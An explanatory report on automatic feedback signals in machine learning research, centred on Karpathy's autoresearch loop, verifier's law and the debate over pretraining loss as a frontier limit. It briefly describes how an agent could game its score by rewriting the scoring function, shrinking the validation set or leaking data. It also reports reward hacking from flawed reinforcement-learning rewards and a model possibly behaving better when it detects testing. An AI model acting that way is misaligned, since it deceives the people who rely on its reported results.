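# Automatic feedback signals in machine learning experiments and the case for automating AI research

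## What a machine learning experiment is and how it gets its verdict

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes out. The result, called a model, is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training. The training program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs (the loss), shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The loss for each token is low if the model gave that token a high probability and high if it did not, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens.

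In an experiment, researchers usually change something about the training process, train again, and compare the results. They often change hyperparameters, the settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as the number of layers in the model or the size of each adjustment to its weights. The comparison is normally based on a number that a program computes. In this report, a feedback signal is any result of an experiment that a program can compute and act on without a human judging it. Because such signals are quick and cheap to get in machine learning, many people expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. This is the checkable-work argument, and its strength depends on how much the signals can be trusted.

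A small project by Andrej Karpathy from March 2026 illustrates the whole arrangement. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding employees and later led AI at Tesla.

### A loop of five-minute experiments

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an AI agent a small but real training setup and lets it experiment overnight. The agent is a language model, such as Claude or Codex, that can edit files and run commands. It edits train.py, which contains the small model and its training procedure in about 630 lines of code. It must not change prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and evaluation. The human writes program.md, a page of plain-language instructions to the agent.

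In each turn of the loop, the agent looks at the current code and its past attempts, picks an idea and edits train.py. It then starts a training run, which lasts five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). At the end, the script prints a validation score, which is the model's loss on text it did not train on, converted to bits per byte so that models with different vocabularies can be compared. If the score is the lowest so far, the agent saves the change and starts the next experiment from there. Otherwise, it restores the old file. When a run crashes, the agent tries a few repairs and drops the idea if they fail. Its instructions are to keep going indefinitely and never ask a human for input. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

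Most single changes are routine. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of how such loops narrow their search over time, reprints some edits that one loop accepted. At iteration 14 the agent raised a constant in the optimizer (the rule that turns the measured error into parameter adjustments) from 0.95 to 0.97. At iteration 27 it replaced one standard normalisation layer with another. Karpathy's own log, which Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, records 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. The kept changes included halving the batch size, increasing the number of layers from eight to nine, and doubling one learning rate (which sets how far each adjustment goes).

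Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, used a program to extract the named settings from Karpathy's training file and found 14, four of them learning rates for different parts of the model. The model has about 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

An experiment's score also depends on chance. Training starts from random parameter values set by a number called the seed, so identical code run with different seeds ends at slightly different scores. The results of whole searches vary too. Ferreira and colleagues gave each of their search methods 24 hours under three seeds, and one method finished at 0.9741 with its best seed and 0.9829 with its worst. A loop that keeps every change that improves the score will therefore keep some that improved it only by chance.

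### Why the evaluation file and the clock stay fixed

A model can score well on its own training text by memorising it, so researchers divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and the other two are held out. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set for a final check once those choices are made. Autoresearch's loop uses a validation set but no test set. VentureBeat reported that one early user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation data.

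Everything that defines the score is in a file the agent may not edit. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which reuses autoresearch as a test task for another agent, lists the file's contents: the time budget, the maximum passage length, the amount of validation text, and the functions that load the data and compute the score. The agent may not edit the data files either. Changing any item on the list could lower the score without improving the model. An agent that could shrink the validation sample might end up scoring itself on a short, easy stretch of text. One that could edit the data loader might let validation text into training, and one that could rewrite the scoring function could make it output any score.

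Only an instruction in program.md protects the evaluation function. According to a set of notes on the code titled *karpathy/autoresearch*, no technical barrier keeps the agent from altering the function, and the check that stops training after 300 seconds is in train.py, the file the agent edits. The instruction was enough in Karpathy's setup, with the agents he used, but anyone who copies the design is also relying on the agent to comply.

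The time limit keeps an agent from winning round after round by letting the program run longer. Training for longer nearly always lowers the loss, up to a point, and so does a larger model if it gets enough time. With the limit, each experiment tests how far a design gets in five minutes on this machine, so a change helps only if its benefit outweighs the time it uses. Halving the batch means that each adjustment draws on half as much text and takes about half as long, so the program fits in roughly twice as many adjustments. In Karpathy's log, this improved the result. Adding a ninth layer, with the model's width held about the same, slowed every adjustment down, but the layer stayed in because its benefit outweighed the effect of making fewer adjustments.

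Karpathy says the design makes experiments directly comparable whatever the agent changes, and that the search finds the best model for the hardware at hand. However, scores from different machines are not comparable. A setting that works best after five minutes on a small model may also do worse than others in a longer run on a larger one, so a gain in the loop needs checking at a bigger scale.

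### What the loop found

In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the validation score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or just under 3%. The better-known result came from a longer run on Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the fuller training program that he cut down to make autoresearch. Working on a 12-layer model for about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss and whose gains added up. Karpathy then applied all of them to a 24-layer model, and its "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

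nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines time to GPT-2 as the time that a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a benchmark called CORE. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and CORE combines 22 such evaluations into one score. The 11% refers to the large model's training time, which was measured afterwards, while the agent worked on reducing the small model's loss. That loss served as a proxy, a measurement that is easier to obtain than the quantity one cares about and stands in for it. In this case, improving the proxy also shortened the large model's training time.

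The figures come from Karpathy's posts on X, and the accounts of them agree. A leaderboard entry in his repository, dated March 4, 2026, confirms the starting point of 2.02 hours. He later reported a second round that started at 1.8 hours and reached 1.65 after he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, mistakenly writes that the agent found 20 optimizations that improved the training time; the agent's experiments measured validation loss.

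On the same leaderboard, the entry just before autoresearch had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%, by switching to a different training dataset. People made that change, and the rules of autoresearch forbid changes of that kind because the data files are locked. Still, the agent found improvements in code that Karpathy, who had done this sort of work by hand for about twenty years, had believed was already well tuned. It found that a missing multiplier had left the model's attention (the mechanism by which it weighs earlier words) too diffuse, that one component had no regularization (a penalty that keeps its values from growing too large), and that the limit on how far back the model's attention could reach was tighter than necessary. A patient colleague might have caught these oversights in review. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy himself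 did not regard these findings as novel or groundbreaking research.

Some critics thought even the method was old, since automated machine learning (AutoML) has used programs to search over model designs and settings for years. Karpathy answered that earlier versions were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. Ferreira and colleagues tested both approaches on Karpathy's task, giving each method 24 hours of GPU time. A standard statistical search over 14 settings lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.9768 on average. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, free to rewrite the training code, reached 0.9770, and weaker language models did worse. The comparison used models from early 2026, on a task where adjusting a few settings can improve the score a lot. It still suggests that much of the improvement in such experiments comes from the feedback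 signal, since a search program with no knowledge of language models could use it about equally well.

Kahn points out that the agent was not improving itself but adjusting a different model, much smaller and less sophisticated than the one that ran it. Karpathy nonetheless expects every leading laboratory to work this way, with groups of agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger ones. He also claimed, more broadly, that agents can take over the search for improvements in any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy.

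### What one verdict costs

*nanochat* puts the rent of a GPU at about $3 an hour. At that price, a five-minute experiment costs 25 cents and a hundred of them run overnight cost $25, not counting the cost of running the agent.

Drug trials give much slower feedback. Their organisers must recruit patients, give some of them a placebo or the existing treatment, and wait months or years for a difference to show. Diets are even harder to test, because people stray from them and misremember what they ate, and the outcomes that matter most, such as heart disease, can take decades to appear. Trying 700 changes to a diet one after another, building on each success as the agent did, would take 350 years at six months per change, whereas the agent took two days. The agent could also return to exactly the previous state after every failure, which no one can do with a patient, and its roughly 680 discarded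 ideas harmed nobody.

A drug trial can measure whether patients recover, but five minutes of training shows only whether a small model predicts text slightly better than it did before. Researchers have to infer whether that gain would lead to a better or more useful large model. Medical researchers take a similar shortcut, with similar risks, when they measure blood pressure instead of strokes.

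Autoresearch also covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then makes the model useful through methods such as fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Prediction loss is a poor guide to whether a chat model solves a problem correctly, so developers use benchmarks. Those listed in nanochat's quickstart guide include GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

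Across these stages, machine learning experiments give three main kinds of automatic signal:

- The loss curve, a plot of the loss as training proceeds, arrives during the run. Karpathy watches it in *nanochat* against the number of adjustments, the elapsed time and the amount of computation. It can show within minutes that a run is failing.
- The held-out metric arrives after the run and is a single number, such as the validation score in autoresearch. It lets a program rank any two experiments, and autoresearch acts on nothing else.
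- The benchmark score comes from setting the trained model a fixed collection of tasks. It usually costs more to compute, and it lies closer to what people want from a model. It can also disagree with the held-out metric: when Karpathy raised the batch size in *nanochat* in February 2026, the validation loss got slightly worse, from 0.74504 to 0.74645, while the CORE score improved from 0.2578 to 0.2602.

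## Deciding whether a research problem can be judged automatically

The checkable-work argument has three premises:

1. Much AI research consists of changing something and reading a number.
2. The number is cheap and quick to get, and programs can compute it for many experiments in parallel.
3. AI does best where such numbers exist.

If all three hold, AI research should be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026). He put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He thinks the field advances mainly when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again, and that much of the remaining research consists of varying existing experiments. He doubts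 that AI can yet invent radical new ideas but thinks it may not need to.

Much of Clark's evidence consists of benchmark scores. For example, Anthropic asks its models to make a small language model's training program run as fast as possible without a GPU. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. A timer can judge this task, so the result supports premise 3. It is not evidence for premise 1, because it does not show how much research a timer could judge. Clark accepts that it is not yet clear how much of AI research, as opposed to AI engineering, AI can automate.

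### Two ways in which easy checking helps

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two reasons for premise 3 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). Easy checking helps developers train a model on a task, and it helps the trained model do the task by trial and error.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a program that checks answers can supply millions of them. Karpathy, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), wrote in December 2025 that this kind of training had become a major new stage in building language models. Models that practised on mathematics and coding puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate steps.

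Developers can train models on research tasks in a similar way. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 write machine learning tasks, most of them built on a real dataset and each with a working baseline and a scoring script. They started from 1,000 topics and ended with 555 usable tasks. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, and the researchers trained three smaller models to imitate its high-scoring attempts. The process needed no human supervision, and it raised the smaller models' average scores on MLGym, a separate set of machine learning tasks, by 5.7% to 9.1%.

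At run time, an agent can write its own tests and use them to check its work for days. A bad decision does little harm, because the next test usually exposes it. Greenblatt estimates that his agents did between three and twelve months' worth of useful work on two large software projects. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, they made as much progress as a strong human professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small tweaks because they were poor at finding good ideas.

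Some tasks can be checked automatically during training but not at run time. For instance, developers can mark a model's exam answers against a key, but the model cannot see the key while it works. Greenblatt thinks AI is much better at tasks it can check for itself than at tasks like these, and that the gap between these and tasks nobody can easily check is smaller. If so, trial and error at run time may account for more of AI's success than training does.

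Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a pattern that fits both explanations. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts and no external tools. That limit restricts trial and error, but Epoch AI suggests the reason is that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of older data on this benchmark, too little to rule out a change.

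The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that research agents have succeeded most clearly when they pair a language model with an automatic checker. Some of the best support for premise 3 comes from computer-checked mathematics. In a 2026 run that Clark describes, an AI system proved a conjecture in quantum computing by the third day and then improved the result twice. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the final version.

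Easy checking may not fully explain AI's success on large software tasks, however. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the forum LessWrong points out that the largest tasks Greenblatt cites are also easy to split up, so a giant team could do them even if each person knew little about the whole project. If AI succeeds mainly because the tasks can be divided, it may do worse on research that is easy to check but hard to divide.

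### Verifier's law and its forerunners

Premise 3 is only useful if one can tell which tasks count as checkable. The AI researcher Jason Wei offered a test in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). According to his "verifier's law", the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

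- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei explains that training adjusts a model in many small steps, and that quick, clean checks allow more steps and make each one more informative. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. He adds that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Checking a program by reading it is slow, but someone who first writes thorough tests can then check any number of programs quickly.

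Wei says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, though he does not measure the relation. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade have the first four properties. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so they can't be used to measure how much worse AI does on such tasks.

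Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had a similar idea much earlier. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its errors, and the system cannot grow beyond what they can keep track of. His examples were two game-playing programs. The chess computer Deep Blue could check a move by searching the positions that might follow, but it never assessed the scoring function it relied on, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function. Autoresearch is like Deep Blue, since its agent can test any change against the validation score but cannot test whether the score is a good one.

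Karpathy put forward his version in a November 2025 post quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). He considers verifiability the best predictor of what the new kind of software will do well, because it determines how far AI can "practice" a task. To practice, AI must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Starting afresh is not on Wei's list, but it matters in research because a laboratory cannot get back a year spent on the wrong project. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy also doubts that AI's gains on easily checked tasks will carry over smoothly to areas that are harder to measure.

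### Three research problems on Wei's checklist

Wei's properties can also serve as a checklist for deciding whether to leave a research problem to an automatic signal. The table applies them to three problems.

| Property | Tuning an optimizer | Making a chat model more helpful | Choosing next year's research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Passes: a lower loss for the same computation is better | Partly passes: clear for factual questions, disputed for advice | Fails: experts disagree |
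| Fast to verify | Partly passes: minutes for a small model, weeks for a very large one | Passes with a language-model judge, fails with human raters | Fails: a year or more |
| Scalable to verify | Passes, given enough GPUs | Passes with a language-model judge, fails with human raters | Fails: a laboratory can try very few programmes at once |
| Low noise | Passes for large gains, fails for small ones | Depends on the judge | Fails: luck, staff and competitors all affect the outcome |
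| Continuous reward | Passes | Passes with a numerical score | Fails: nobody sees the results of the programmes not chosen |

Tuning an optimizer comes closest to meeting all the criteria. *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle* reports that the autoresearch agent found two faults in Karpathy's optimizer. He had chosen poor values for its betas, which control how much past adjustments influence the next one, and he had not tuned the schedule for weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero.

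By Wei's standard of a few seconds, even a five-minute experiment is slow. Reading the loss takes no time, but someone first has to train the model. Running many experiments in parallel makes up for some of the delay. In a 2026 debate, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt describes an advantage that optimizer tuning also has over mathematics. A researcher who wants to reach a given loss in half the time can see when the work is halfway there, while there is often no such sign of progress in an unfinished proof. Still, Greenblatt does not consider many optimizations of full-scale training cheap to check, because only expensive runs can confirm them.

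Helpfulness is hard to judge automatically because there may be no objectively best reply to a question. One user may want a two-line answer while another wants the reasoning. One solution is to write a rubric for each prompt and have a language-model judge score replies against it. The newsletter Interconnects describes such judges as a replacement for reward models, which learn from human ratings to predict what people will prefer.

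A judge of this kind makes checking fast, scalable and easy to turn into a ranking. Whether it is also low in noise depends on the judge, because Wei's term covers more than random variation. A judge that always scores longer replies higher could return the same verdict every time and still fail, since its scores would reflect length as well as helpfulness. A team that relies on a judge would need to compare some of its verdicts with those of people.

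A research programme fails on every property. Experts often disagree even about finished work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A plan gives reviewers even less evidence than a paper, and a plan that fits on a page may take a year to test. Sutton described the same imbalance in a 2001 note, where even the claim "there is a book on the table" is easy to write down but complex to verify.

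Parts of a research programme may still be checkable. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, raised the example of scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. The idea proved useful because it helped researchers train better large models, but finding that out took far longer and cost far more than a test on a small model. Greenblatt replied that the important ideas in machine learning are simple compared with those in mathematics, and that progress depends more on good intuitions about the details of experiments. If he is right, AI could do much of a programme as a series of small, checkable experiments, but someone would still have to choose which ones to run.

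*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) suggests that some tasks look uncheckable only because current models are bad at them. It tested whether twelve models could reproduce a 2018 experiment on debates between AI systems, and marked their attempts against 14 requirements. Almost no attempt met all of them before GPT-5, but the number met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have had almost nothing to grade. However, the 14 requirements could be written because other people had already done the experiment, and nobody has such a list for research that hasn't been done yet.

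The checklist also gives its properties no weights, although some failures are easier to fix than others. More computers can make up for a slow check, but not for disagreement about what counts as good. That may be why one commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other kinds.

### Which premise each objection attacks

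Premise 1 faces the objection that much research has no numerical measure of success. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) groups researchers' descriptions of their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Automatic signals mainly help with running experiments and with part of the analysis. Greenblatt concedes that most current research at AI companies either needs resource-intensive evaluation or depends on taste and judgment. He expects that AI which excelled only at tasks that take few resources to check would give companies a moderate speed-up before something else held them back.

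Three other objections concern premise 2, that the number is cheap. The first is that a difference between two experiments may be due to chance. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, Karpathy found that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. Suppose it takes ten runs with different seeds to confirm a small gain. Testing an idea then costs $2.50 instead of 25 cents, and a night of a hundred runs tests ten ideas instead of a hundred.

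Reusing the same test may make it unreliable, a problem an early autoresearch user asked Karpathy about. Computing the score again is always cheap, but getting fresh held-out data may not be, and the GPU bill does not include that expense.

The computation may also be faulty. Cai and colleagues accepted a task if GPT-5 could work through it without an error and the scoring script returned a finite number. On 72 of the 555 tasks, GPT-5 never produced a valid solution. The researchers treat this as a sign that the tasks are hard, but a broken scoring script could have caused the same result. Someone would have to inspect the scripts to find out, and premise 2 doesn't count that person's time.

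A final objection to premise 3 is that raising a score counts as doing well only if the score reflects what the researchers want. Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks. Almost any benchmark is a task that a program can check, so laboratories can raise the score by training models on similar tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, raised a related concern in its *Research Update* (2025). It had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle software tasks that take a person about an hour. Yet in its trial with working developers, which included many tasks of that length, AI tools slowed people down. METR suggested that part of the gap arose because its tests used automatic scoring, while much real work cannot be scored automatically.

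## Choosing the number: pretraining loss and what it leaves out

Pretraining loss is the measure of success in optimizer tuning, the easiest of the three problems above to check, and it is also the number that autoresearch's agent tries to lower. Before a team uses loss to guide its research, it needs to know exactly what loss measures and how often the model with the lower loss is the better one.

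### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

To compute a model's loss on held-out text, a program takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in turn, averages the logarithms over the text, and reverses the sign:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token. Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss and measure it in nats. Suppose a model gave four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/100. They contribute 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 4.61 nats, and the loss is the average, 2.19. The token with a 1% probability accounts for more than half of the total.

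Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

The software company ZeroEntropy explains a perplexity of 10 as the uncertainty of guessing among ten equally likely options. It gives a perplexity of about 30 for GPT-2 on a standard set of Wikipedia text, and 5 to 10 for strong modern models on varied held-out text.

Both numbers depend on how the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) does its cutting. A tokenizer that produces short tokens gives the model more predictions to make, but each one is easier, so the average loss per token falls. As the notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* point out, a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. Bits per byte corrects for this by spreading the total loss over the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer:

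bits per byte = loss ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token has a perplexity of e^2.0, or 7.39. If its tokens average 4.5 bytes, its score is 2.0 ÷ (0.693 × 4.5), or 0.641 bits per byte. A second model has a higher loss, 2.1 nats per token, and a higher perplexity, 8.17. But it is the better model, because its tokens average 5 bytes and its score is therefore 2.1 ÷ (0.693 × 5), or 0.606 bits per byte. On a text of 45,000 bytes, the first model makes 10,000 predictions at 2.0 nats each, a total of 20,000 nats, and the second makes 9,000 at 2.1 nats each, a total of 18,900.

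Bits per byte also shows how far a model could compress a text. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, so a compression program built on the first model could store it in about 8% of the space. The correction works only when both models are tested on the same text, because computer code and poetry, for example, differ in how predictable they are.

### Why researchers steer by loss

Pretraining loss can be measured on any held-out text without labels, because the correct answer at each position is the next token. A benchmark needs people to write questions and agree on the answers.

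Loss also changes smoothly, while benchmark scores can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each token right, it answers correctly about 0.1% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.22 and then to 0.05. The first step lowers the loss more but adds only 11 points to the benchmark score, while the second adds 49. A researcher watching only the benchmark might have abandoned the project before the score rose much.

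The main reason to trust loss is that researchers can predict it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a power law as they added parameters, data or computation. With a well-chosen model size for each amount of computation, loss was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%. A team can use the same exponent to calculate that a change that lowers the loss by 1% has about the same effect as using 22% more computation.

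Kaplan's team concluded that most of any extra computation should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's learning-rate schedules, which did not suit the length of each run. They then tested the finding at full scale with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so its training took about as much computation as Gopher's. It beat Gopher on MMLU by more than seven percentage points, so a plan based on loss alone produced a more capable model.

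OpenAI used the same method for GPT-4. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. OpenAI could measure this loss on private files at any time, which matters when public tests become unreliable. Weights & Biases, which sells experiment-tracking software, reports that the GPT-4.5 team also relied on held-out internal code, because training data drawn from much of the internet often includes public benchmark questions.

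### A proposal to measure the frontier by loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He reasoned that a predictor is equivalent to a compressor, so progress in compression should explain much of the progress in AI. He published the perplexity of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

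Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity (another name for loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he does not know which abilities they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

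For the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published loss curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. If the faster rate held, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window between two and three months later.

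Part of the drop may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collected early reactions, including the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion of a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledged that the held-out set was small. The measurement also uses OpenAI's own code, so models trained on more code would improve on it faster than on other text. Another worry was that OpenAI had changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for it.

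Differences between tokenizers make it even harder to compare companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token is lower, and Anthropic would look closer to any limit set on loss per token. Several OpenAI employees replied that it would be easy to adjust for this. Companies could measure loss in bits per byte, for example, provided that they also agreed on the text.

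### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

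His main objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he set the loss of several models beside their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds this index by combining results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models released years apart. Anthropic keeps its own version. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. 机器之心 reports these figures:

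| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the same figures, rounded. He adds that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The 0.279 in the lower rows therefore does not show that the Sonnets predict better than o3.

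o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, while its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 improved the loss by 0.028, fourteen times as much, but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of, say, 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The three Sonnets gained 10.5 points with no change in loss.

Anthropic partly produced the index scores, and a company arguing against a rival's proposal chose the examples. But the losses of the OpenAI models come from OpenAI, and the scores also rise without Anthropic's private tests. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its public scale. It also finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Don't Worry About the Vase interprets OpenAI's curve the same way and concludes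 that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

The gap arises because researchers compute the loss on the base model, the model at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss also doesn't test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, because the model predicts each token from the correct text before it. A reasoning model solving a problem writes thousands of tokens, each of which depends on those it has already written, and a single one may decide whether the answer is right. If a better model raises the probability of one decisive token in a thousand from 10% to 50% and leaves the other 999 unchanged, the average loss over those tokens falls by only 0.0016 nats.

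The two measures also disagreed in 2026, this time in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a research note in which METR staff try to explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster while neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a similar acceleration. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. OpenAI's models would then have improved at prediction in some periods and at using their output in others, and a capability index would reflect the combined effect. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

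### Kaplan's other drawbacks and the case for the measure

Kaplan's second objection to pretraining loss is that a developer can easily make it look worse, an example of Goodhart's law. 机器之心 lists some of the methods he describes: changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the evaluation text drift from that of the training text. Each can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers never see the loss, so they don't complain. To lower its capability score, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

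He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the reward of just one can teach a model to chase scores. He cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason.

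How much these two objections matter depends on how the loss is used. A company near an agreed limit has a reason to report a high loss, while a researcher or research agent has a reason to lower it. When the text is fixed and the scoring script is locked, it is hard to lower the loss without predicting the text better. The easy tricks Kaplan lists would only make an autoresearch experiment fail. His objection about reinforcement learning applies to both uses, because a researcher can't tell from a lower loss what the later stages will add.

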